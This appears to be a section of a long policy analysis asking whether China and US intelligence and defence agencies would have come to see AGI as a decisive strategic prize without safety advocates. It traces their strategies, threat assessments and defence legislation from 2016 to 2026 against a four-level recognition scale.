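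The wave of strategies is strong evidence that states would have recognized AI's economic importance without advocates, and decent evidence that some would have connected it with national power. But none of the governments in the table of strategies made AGI a goal, so none reached level 3, and the wave is almost no evidence that states would have come to see AGI as a decisive prize by 2019.

Signs of advocates' influence are scarce. The most convincing is a short passage on long-term safety in the research plan that the White House published alongside its policy report. The passage discusses recursive self-improvement and calls for research on systems that can learn human values, two ideas closely associated with the safety community at the time. Advocates' work had probably reached the people who drafted the plan and led them to recommend safety research rather than a race. SPRI's summary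 also lists the safety and security of AI systems as one of the plan's seven priorities, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary engineers could easily have suggested it.

Stanford HAI's summaries for the other countries in the table contain none of the safety community's distinctive concerns. They mention ethics, but many others also promoted ethics, including privacy campaigners and the European Commission. Some officials may have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decided not to mention it, but if so, it seems to have had little effect on what they funded.

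A South Korean news report hints at a less obvious way advocates may have influenced governments. During the AlphaGo match, ETNews reported that Elon Musk had invested $10 million in AI research at MIT, citing this as a sign of how fierce the competition in AI had become. The newspaper was probably describing Musk's 2015 gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a group co-founded by Tegmark, who teaches at MIT, for research on keeping AI safe. If so, South Korean readers saw one of the safety community's biggest donations presented as a reason to move faster on AI.

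## China's attention to AI from AlphaGo to the 2026 Five-Year Plan

Of the great powers, China came closest to having to judge AI without advocates. Its leaders could see the same advances in AI as everyone else, but they had far less contact with the Western safety community than officials in Washington or London did. Some of that community's ideas still reached China. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) describes a 2017 book from the internet company Tencent's research institute that discusses in detail the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute had drawn up at a conference that January.

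The table gives the central government's recognition level at each date. At level 1, the government treats AI as a useful sector. At level 2, it treats AI as central to national power, and at level 3, it names AGI as a goal. Nothing in the record clearly reaches level 4, the belief that AGI is a decisive prize.

| Date | What Chinese leaders did | Recognition level |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Planned for robots, chips and the spread of the internet | 1 |
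| 2016 | Listed AI among 69 industrial tasks, while the military studied AlphaGo | 1, but 2 in the military |
| July 2017 | Published a national AI development plan | 2 |
| October 2018 | Held a Politburo session on AI | 2 |
| April 2023 | Called for the development of 通用人工智能, which may or may not mean AGI | 2, with words that might fit 3 |
| Early 2025 | Met the founder of DeepSeek | 2 |
| April and August 2025 | Held a second Politburo session and issued the "AI+" plan | 2 |
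| March 2026 | Called for exploring paths to 通用人工智能 | 2, or a weak 3 |

### Robots, rivalry and Go

The Chinese government was planning for technologies related to AI long before a computer beat Lee Sedol. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a 15-year science plan with 16 "megaprojects" in fields such as chips and nuclear reactors. Two industrial programs followed in 2015, one to modernize manufacturing and one to spread the internet through the economy. According to Ding, the Chinese military also decided to invest more in AI in response to a strategy the Pentagon announced in 2014 for keeping its technological lead.

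AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 set off the year's biggest spike in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine. In April, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which Gregory Allen wrote after four trips to China, quotes a publication from the armed forces' joint command center on AI's "enormous potential" in combat command. South Korea's government watched the same match and worried about industry and jobs.

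Civilian planners reacted more slowly. During 2016 they published a robotics plan, a three-year plan for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan, and a plan for strategic industries that placed AI sixth among 69 tasks, behind rural broadband and better radio and television networks. In July, four months after the match, the government announced 15 new megaprojects, and AI was not one of them. It added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, only in February 2017. So even if AlphaGo shocked the leadership immediately, AI took most of a year to join the government's heavily funded projects.

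### The plan of July 2017

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best Go player, at a tournament in China. The government banned news outlets from covering the match. Ding suggests it may have done so to protect national pride. On July 20 the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

Two professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions, according to Quartz. Ding reports that they called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Both accounts come from the *New York Times*, which did not name the professors. The two were in a good position to know, but their word is weak evidence for a claim about an entire government.

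Ding found that the plan mostly formalized a focus that ministries, companies and local governments already shared. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Ding also cites analysts who noticed similarities between the plan and the AI reports that the Obama White House had begun publishing in October 2016. The State Council wrote that the major developed countries were making AI a strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China had to respond. AlphaGo probably brought the plan forward and made it more ambitious, but foreign plans gave Chinese officials a reason to write one even without AlphaGo.

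One of those American documents contained a passage on recursive self-improvement and human values, so the drafters may have come across advocates' ideas secondhand. Little of this seems to have reached the Chinese plan. In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, the risks the State Council names are to jobs, the law, privacy and international relations. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but it did not discuss machines that improve themselves until they surpass people.

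The State Council's plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. It set a target for the core AI industry to produce 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) a year by then, about 100 times its output in 2016. This is level 2. The plan's mention of a "first-mover advantage" sounds a little like the decisive prize, but the plan also recommended open-source sharing and the use of AI in farming, pensions and the courts.

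*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes the agenda as "not a moonshot" and compares it to a list for Santa. It also suggests that the science ministry, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant, helped shape the agenda. Ministries competing for authority can evidently do some of the promotion that one might otherwise credit to advocates.

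The budgets are hard to determine. Allen estimated that national and local governments were spending tens of billions of dollars to carry out this plan and an earlier one for manufacturing, with at least two regional governments promising 100 billion yuan each. But according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the national AI megaproject received only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. Local officials were apparently much keener to build an industry than the central government was to fund one big scientific effort.

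In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the small group that runs the Communist Party. He said that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies and depend less on foreigners for them. Allen concluded from this and from meetings with officials that the leadership considered AI critical to future military and economic power. Fu Ying, a senior legislator, had called that July for cooperation to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI", and other officials told Allen that AI weapons might make wars easier to start. So China had its own official discussion of AI's dangers by 2018, mostly about weapons rather than loss of control.

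### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). An official who uses it could mean AGI, or just a model that can translate, write code and answer questions.

The ambiguity goes back to the 2017 plan. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, quotes the plan's call for "data-driven" theory and mathematical models of 通用人工智能. Jamestown takes this as a sign that Beijing was aiming at general intelligence from the outset, but grammatically "general" could describe either the intelligence or the mathematical models. Jamestown also later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, which seems to conflict with its own quotation.

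If the State Council meant AGI in 2017, it had the idea five years before ChatGPT and then did little about it nationally for years. If it meant general-purpose AI, the same term in later documents, including those from 2026, is by itself weak evidence that the leaders had come to believe in AGI.

Parts of the Chinese state were interested in AGI before ChatGPT. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities. This goal is specific enough to exclude ordinary AI, so it puts the city, though not the central government, at level 3. Jamestown's account of the institute mentions universities, ministries and the city's Party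 committee, but no safety advocates.

According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, China's national leaders in 2017 understood AI mainly through uses such as surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation. By 2020 many in the Party thought China had largely caught up with the United States, because its companies dominated facial recognition. Regulators turned to controlling recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed them that China had fallen behind in a kind of AI they had hardly been watching.

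The Politburo responded in April 2023 by stressing the development of 通用人工智能, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, top leaders had never used the term before. In 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate about what the leaders meant, between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI, so the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that Party media usually clarify big announcements, and that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, did so a couple of months later. Its article used "general-purpose" AI to mean systems that can do several tasks, in contrast to specialized AI, and described it as still at an early stage.

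The funding fits the Skeptic's reading better. The industry ministry included 通用人工智能 in a funding round along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Its projects were supposed to build data centers with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, about 1 percent the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building. Local governments in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced programs under the same name, but these included many ordinary applications, such as health care and city management.

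Regulators were not in much of a hurry either. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to offer it to the public. The Carnegie analysts do report that officials softened their draft rules for generative AI that July, after companies and scholars complained. They attribute the change to the shock of ChatGPT and to a weak economy, which had grown only 3.1 percent in 2022. Even after ChatGPT, then, the leadership was trying to catch up in an important industry, which is level 2.

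### DeepSeek's rise

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones. Within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Liang says openly that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, so both leaders had met someone who believes in it.

They don't seem to have adopted the belief. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang's conversation with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report, in which the government then promised wide use of large AI models and "AI-enabled phones and computers". The government also repeated a slogan from the previous year, "AI+", which means adding AI to other industries. A vice premier said around the same time that China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete without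 restraint.

The Believer's best evidence is that the state-owned Bank of China pledged, also in January, to provide 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The bank's chairman said large models were shaping the global political order. But the money was for the entire AI industry, including robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and it came to $28 billion a year. The backers of Stargate, an American data center project, intended to spend about $100 billion a year.

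Officials also started guarding DeepSeek's staff. The Carnegie analysts cite reports that provincial authorities screened the company's potential investors, told headhunters not to approach its employees, and had some employees hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. Vetted staff are a sign of level 4. But DeepSeek was publishing its model weights, the numbers needed to run a model, for anyone to download. A government that expected AGI to decide the future would presumably restrict access to the models as well as the researchers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that DeepSeek has since become partly state-owned and still intends to keep its weights open.

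### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

The Politburo held a second study session on AI in April 2025. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed. The official summary did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the invited expert was an older researcher known for computer vision. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI rather than racing to AGI. She noted that after ChatGPT the government worked on markets and access to computing power and did not put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

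Jamestown disagrees, calling AGI a top-priority project and arguing that Beijing pursues breakthroughs and deployment together, each supporting the other. In its translation, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". But Xi apparently did not say "decisive", a word that would have mattered a lot. The same article elsewhere translates the same Chinese phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which leaders say about most industries they care about.

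The State Council issued the AI+ plan in August 2025, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown's claim that the plan made "applied AGI" a national benchmark has a similar problem. The passages Jamestown quotes are about AI agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. These count as AGI only if the term covers any capable general model, and by that definition nearly every government with an AI strategy now has an AGI program.

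Jamestown is more convincing about local governments and research bodies. Besides the Beijing institute, it describes a center for AGI software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2024 and a Shanghai program in 2025 that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. All of these have AGI in their official purposes, which shows that China is supporting research on general intelligence, even if it spends far more effort on deployment. ChinaTalk found no centralized push for AGI and no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected it soon, so it judged that the Skeptic had won the debate.

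The Skeptic argues that a chip shortage caused by American export controls does not explain why China didn't build giant clusters. China added an estimated 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered across small data centers, and many were underused. A government convinced that AGI was a decisive prize could have gathered some of them in one place. This would have been difficult because the chips were of uneven quality and had many owners, but there is little sign that anyone in power tried.

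### The 2026 plan and newer models

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets policy through 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. One is a call to explore paths to artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能).

Analysts agree that the wording is cautious. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor confidence in one method. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing doubts that making current models bigger is the only way forward, or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, points out that the government's work report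 for 2026 doesn't mention AGI, which suggests that it was not urgent enough to include in the one-year plan.

The phrase also has a precedent from May 2023, when the city of Beijing promised to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能, by which it meant robots and systems modeled on the brain. National planners may have simply borrowed an idea that the capital had been funding for years. Someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually through robots has less reason to think that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

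The plan's urgency is mostly about chips. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society links its harder tone to American export controls. The plan also discusses AI's effects on employment at length. The only specific AI risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

Several startling models appeared in the following months, including Claude Mythos, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 and which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* relays reports from unnamed sources that officials in Beijing feared someone would use it against China. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), writing from a state-linked institute, warned that concentrating power in a few technology giants could intensify geopolitical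 competition. Mythos was a much more alarming jump than AlphaGo, and it made officials think about national security. But they seem to have feared it as a cyberweapon, which they could do without expecting AGI.

The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow China's gap with the United States. In the state-run *Global Times*, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) celebrated it as the world's largest open-source model and a basis for China's role in governing AI, not as a step toward a decisive lead. Moonshot had given the weights away, but there are signs that this openness has limits. A list of headlines from the Hoover Institution includes a *Financial Times* report that Beijing was asking companies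 how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and star startups.

That September, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said AI had become "far and away" the technology China's leaders cared about most, but that they still saw it as something to add to other industries. Americans, by contrast, tend to judge every new result by whether it brings AGI closer. Chorzempa thought Chinese labs took AGI more seriously than most people believed. If so, the government has for some time been listening to companies that believe in AGI without making AGI the center of policy.

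### Influence at second hand

Advocates could have influenced Beijing without meeting anyone there. Chinese officials follow American policy closely, and Allen found that government bodies routinely translate and analyze reports from Washington's think tanks. Triolo wrote in 2025 that Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States intended to race to AGI to gain "a decisive strategic advantage" over them, which is nearly or exactly Bostrom's phrase. If advocates helped introduce the idea to Washington, they also helped introduce it to Beijing as a threat from a rival.

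The US chip controls of October 2022 are a more concrete example. The Carnegie analysts recall that the controls at first looked like a possibly existential threat to Chinese AI, and China's drive for self-reliance has grown since. One of the people linked to the controls had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. That person's influence on the policy is very uncertain, because American officials had plenty of ordinary military reasons to keep advanced chips from China. But even a small contribution to the controls could have mattered more in Beijing than a large number of essays.

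In August 2026 a Sina Finance column by 余华莘 introduced Chinese readers to existential risk, using work from the Future of Humanity Institute and Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. The column summarizes the series' forecasts of AGI by about 2030 and a technological contest between nations. The argument is therefore available in Chinese, but the column isn't evidence that any official has acted on it.

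The clearest signs of advocates' influence are in what Chinese leaders say about AI's dangers. At the April 2025 session, Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks and called AI a potential global public good. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought Xi had taken the phrase "global public good" from statements like the one scientists signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in 2024. The phrase alone is weak evidence of influence, because Chinese diplomats often talk about public goods.

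In September 2026 three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and Cowhig (2026) translated a *Global Times* report that repeated the warning to Chinese readers. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes China dismissing such talk as "fearmongering". Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

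The term 智能爆发 in the *Qiushi* article could mean an "intelligence explosion" in I. J. Good's sense or, more loosely, a burst of progress in AI. The article also did not call for slowing down. Even so, some people near the top of the Party seem to have recognized the danger before their government committed itself to pursuing AGI, which is the reverse of Karnofsky's story.

Beijing may also find it easy to ignore foreign advocates. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers will take AI safety seriously only if they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. They could well treat foreign claims about AGI's importance the same way. In September 2026, Trump ordered American agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The scholar Jiang Yuhao replied in a Chinese policy journal that the new name did nothing to solve AI's failure to raise productivity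 outside the technology industry (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

### Which premises the Chinese case supports

China treated AI as central to national power by July 2017, 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and probably before most of its officials had heard of the safety community. This supports the first two premises of the claim that states would have found out anyway, if "found out" means reaching level 2. A capability jump, foreign plans and ambitious ministries were enough. Advocates could have sped this up by a year at most, since the military was already studying AI and planners were already writing their plans.

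China's record weakens the third premise, that these sources convey the idea of AGI as a prize. By 2026 Chinese leaders had seen AlphaGo, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mythos. They had heard American labs promise AGI for years and had met a Chinese founder who promised the same. Their response focused on factories, chips and AI agents. A large, rich and suspicious state with excellent engineers would be a likely candidate to conclude from a startling model, without advocates, that AGI is the decisive prize, but in ten years China has not clearly done so.

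Chan observes in *Does China care about AGI?* that Chinese and American policymakers have similar views of what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space. AI is the puzzling exception, because Beijing seems not to care about the "race to AGI" that preoccupies Washington. Something specific to AI must explain the difference. One possible explanation is advocates, since AI has a movement devoted to its ultimate importance and fusion does not. Another is American labs, which are richer than Chinese ones and talk widely about AGI.

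We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, and other differences might explain the gap too. China has fewer advanced chips, a weaker economy and a huge manufacturing sector that can use ordinary AI right away. Its rulers also dislike technologies they can't control. Any of these could make a government focus on deployment even if advocates had briefed it regularly. China could also have a secret AGI project, though it would be strange to hide one while letting its best labs publish their weights.

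China also partly supports the argument that governments already do most of what a believer in AGI would want. It has spent heavily on chip factories, including a $47 billion fund that narrower economic or military goals could justify equally well. But a believer would also have concentrated the chips, which China left spread around the country. So anyone who persuades Beijing that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, whether an advocate, a lab or an American official, could still change its policy a great deal.

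## What intelligence and defence agencies noticed on their own

Soviet spies alerted Moscow to the Western atomic bomb projects in 1941. The claim that states would have recognized AGI's importance without advocates assumes that intelligence services would have alerted them in much the same way. The American services are the best place to check this because they are large and well funded, and nearly every year they publish a summary of what worries them.

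### From a clue to a budget

An agency turns a clue about a technology into action in roughly five steps. Collectors gather information, anything from an intercepted call to a patent. Forecasters estimate how quickly the technology could improve, and analysts judge what a rival might do with it. Someone then warns the country's leaders, who change a budget or a policy if they believe the warning.

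AGI is difficult for intelligence agencies at nearly every step of their work. Analysts who suspect a nuclear weapons program know to look for uranium purchases and enrichment plants, but there is no agreed list of signs for an AGI program. A huge data center may be used to train an ambitious model or to recommend videos. In a September speech, Clapper (2016), then the director of national intelligence, said it was difficult to predict how technology would affect national security. He mentioned AI alongside self-driving cars and gave Uber and Airbnb as examples of disruption.

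Agencies' existing priorities also made AGI's importance harder to notice. The Hoover Institution describes American agencies as having become "hardwired to fight terrorism" after the attacks of September 2001. An agency organized to find people and weapons probably hires few specialists who can tell whether a machine learning paper matters. American agencies also mostly watch foreigners, while the labs that most wanted to build AGI were in London and San Francisco, so officials presumably learned about AlphaGo from public sources.

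The agencies tried to get better at forecasting. IARPA, which funds research for them, ran a tournament from 2011 in which teams competed to predict world events, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock led the winning team. Another IARPA program tried to spot emerging fields automatically from the language of papers and patents. A tool like that could have shown that deep learning was growing fast, but not whether it led to AGI.

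Intellipedia, the intelligence agencies' internal version of Wikipedia, gives a limited view of what ordinary intelligence staff had at hand. It has separate editions on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. In response to a public records request, the NSA (2017) released the entries on AI as they stood in January 2016. The secret edition had a short definition that apparently nobody had changed since 2007. The top-secret edition had a copy of an old Wikipedia article, under a notice inviting readers to add classified information. The page was still marked unclassified, and the NSA removed only internal web addresses and employees' names before releasing it.

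The copied article did mention Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, and one footnote linked to a 2006 CNN story with Bostrom's name in its web address. So the idea had reached the top-secret network from the public internet. The unclassified edition noted that no one had achieved "strong AI" and that the field had moved on. The NSA warns that Intellipedia is not the agencies' coordinated position, and the agencies would keep serious assessments elsewhere. Still, these pages show little sign of excitement two months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

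### The Pentagon wants AI for its wars

The Pentagon moved earlier than the intelligence agencies. In 2014 it announced the Third Offset Strategy, which also prompted the Chinese military to invest more in AI. An "offset" is a technological edge that makes up for an opponent's advantages, as nuclear weapons did in the 1950s and precision weapons did later. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who championed the strategy, had co-written a think tank report on robotic warfare before he took the job. By 2016 he had put AI and autonomous machines at the center of the strategy.

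JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, studied AI and AGI for the Pentagon in a report dated January 2017. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), the panel wrote that defense planners regarded AI, along with better ways for people and computers to work together, as "the key enabling technology" of the Third Offset. The Third Offset was meant to gain an advantage over "near-peer adversaries", meaning China and Russia, so this is clearly level 2.

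JASON was dismissive about AGI, which it understood as a humanlike ability to pursue long-term goals. It saw no progress in AGI comparable to the recent progress in AI, and said weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" toward machines that could set their own goals. It was more worried that nobody knew how to test neural networks well enough to trust them in lethal systems, a problem it called a potential roadblock.

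Someone evidently thought AGI was worth asking about, perhaps partly because advocates' warnings were in the newspapers by 2016. The answer was that AGI was remote, which matched what the White House had published three months earlier. A government whose best scientists say AGI is not near has little reason to race for it, whether or not advocates prompted the question.

In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven used machine learning to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) reports that the military was already using AI in its operations in Iraq and Syria. The military adopted AI to meet its own needs, which did not require anyone to believe in superintelligence.

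An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published in 2018, put the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI at just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016. American technology companies invested an estimated $20 billion to $30 billion that year, at least 30 times as much. The report also told Congress that experts generally expected general AI to be "many decades" away.

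Congress then created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, with Work as his deputy, and other members came from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The report's chapters on defense include *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, and the commission recommended that the government spend $32 billion a year on nondefense AI research by 2026. Spending in 2025 was about a tenth of that. The commission's recommendations fit level 2. They also show how much the state's own view of AI depended on companies, since executives from firms that sold AI and computing power to the government helped write them.

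Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which in 2025 proposed a moonshot for AGI. The project shared the commission's interest in national competition, but by then the labs were promising AGI within a few years.

### What the annual threat assessments said

The director of national intelligence presents a worldwide threat assessment to Congress each year. In the public versions, AI went from a passing mention to a major theme.

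| Date | How the agencies described AI | Recognition level |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Computers that make autonomous decisions and may disrupt labor markets | 1 |
| May 2017 | A field in which rivals' progress has "potentially profound and broad" implications | 2, weakly |
| January 2019 | A "global race" that will speed up "application-specific" systems | 2 |
| 2024 | A technology "moving into its industrial age" | 2 |
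| 2025 | A field in which China wants to become the "most influential" power by 2030 | 2 |
| March 2026 | A "defining technology for the 21st century" | 2 |

The Senate's 2016 hearing on national security threats came a month before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the year's most famous jump in AI capability. Clapper gave AI one sentence, straight after one about household devices connected to the internet (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 2017). The written assessment, quoted in Schneier's *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (2016), treated AI mainly as something that would make cyberattacks worse. The agencies had at least put AI on their list of concerns before AlphaGo's win, but this was hardly recognition of its strategic importance.

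US intelligence agencies noticed AlphaGo. In *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, Coats (2017) wrote that its victory at Go, semi-autonomous cars and personal assistants had "drawn global attention to the field". He also cited foreign governments' inclusion of AI in their science strategies. His seven sentences on AI warned of accidents, unemployment, more cyberattacks and better foreign weapons. Two months later, China published its national AI plan.

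The agencies soon began to worry about losing an advantage. C4ISRNET's *How artificial intelligence went from an advantage to a worldwide threat* reports that at the 2018 hearing, the head of the agency that analyzes satellite imagery spoke about capabilities "we used to hold exclusively". In that year's assessment, Coats warned that new technologies would help adversaries build weapons that strike "farther, faster, and harder", according to Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community*. ODNI, the director's office, adopted a strategy to give analysts AI tools because the spread of sensors and computing threatened to erode what had been unique American strengths.

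In their 2019 assessment, the agencies expected the "global race" to produce highly capable systems for particular applications, not AGI. NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019) quotes the relevant sentence.

*US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) compares the three most recent US threat assessments. In 2024 the agencies worried about new chemical weapons and about governments using generative AI to repress people abroad. In 2025 they wrote about Russia's use of AI against drones and China's national strategy. In 2026 they presented AI less as a separate threat than as a force affecting all the others, close to how Ding would describe a general-purpose technology. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) notes that "Technological challenges" had by then become one of the assessment's three main parts.

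In the spoken version, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators that China was the most capable competitor in AI and that humans must remain in control of how it is used. She did not mention AGI. She came fairly close to describing a decisive prize when she said that early developers of quantum computers would gain "an extraordinary technological advantage over others". So the agencies were willing to talk about a prize for being first, and more than three years after ChatGPT they publicly attached it to quantum computing.

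The public threat assessments may not show everything the agencies know about AGI. Schneier points out that the annual document is a short summary of a much longer classified one, and that it also prepares Congress for budget requests. Nobody outside the government knows what the classified assessments contain about AGI. Politics also affects the public ones. Defense One found that AI disinformation was a prominent subject in 2024 but had almost vanished from them by 2026, after the Trump administration dismantled much of the government's work against it. The disinformation itself had not stopped. AGI could be missing for similar reasons, or because the agencies prefer not to reveal what they know about foreign labs.

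Even so, ten years without a public warning about AGI counts against the premise that intelligence services alone would have alerted the state to it. People inside the system do not appear to hold a different view privately, either. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), which Goldman co-wrote while a strategist at the NSA, describes AI technologies as "diffusing widely" and gaining new military and intelligence uses. The race in its subtitle is for "analytic superiority", meaning better use of data in war.

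### The reported "AGI Manhattan Project" in China

The best-known case of intelligence officials considering a foreign race to AGI began with a claim from a lab. In 2017 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and allegedly used the claim to argue for government funding. The agencies found no evidence of any such project, and one official called it a "sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the New Yorker investigation that reported this. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* adds that Altman made the claim repeatedly, but it relies on the same investigation, so the two articles don't confirm each other.

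The investigation also describes a "countries plan" that OpenAI's leaders discussed, in which the company would play governments against one another. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which "all of the nations need to give us funding". The company dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. In PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI responds to the account of this plan but not to the China claim, saying it had been considering frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations".

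The default-response argument depends on agencies recognizing AGI's importance on their own. If the account of the China claim is accurate, a lab told the agencies about AGI, and they checked and were not persuaded. Their finding could have been wrong, because an agency with no agreed signs to look for might miss a real program. But it fits China's national plan of July 2017, which was mainly about building an industry.

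When Szilard warned Roosevelt in 1939 about a German bomb, nobody in Washington could check whether Germany was making much effort to build one, and it was not. Officials apparently could check the 2017 claim, which seems to have led to nothing. This offers some reassurance that a false alarm about AGI will not automatically start a race, but less for warnings that officials cannot test, such as a forecast that AGI will arrive in three years.

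The episode also makes it harder to treat labs and intelligence services as separate sources of attention to AGI. If the officials had believed Altman and passed his warning to the president, a historian might later have found an intelligence report about China's AGI program and concluded that the agencies had noticed on their own.

### Congress tells the Pentagon to study AGI

AGI eventually made it into defense law. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run a project to build superintelligence, recounts that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essays brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. A congressional commission recommended such a project that November. In December 2025, the annual defense bill included a new Pentagon committee to examine the military implications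 of AGI and other advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

The bill became law on December 18. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) says that the Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 2026, and that the committee meets every quarter and must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Its members are senior defense officials. According to Lawfare, they have to forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, and plan for systems such as AGI. Another section of the law tells the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

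An earlier Senate bill, listed in Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial*, called for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same deadline. The final law kept AGI among the committee's subjects but dropped it from the name. In their legal summary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the law, many meant to get the military to adopt AI faster.

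This is somewhere between levels 2 and 3 on the recognition scale. The Pentagon has an office responsible for AGI, which is a mark of level 3. But the office's job is to study and prepare for AGI, which a government could do without wanting to build it. Advice on protecting models from theft also falls well short of the closed sites of level 4.

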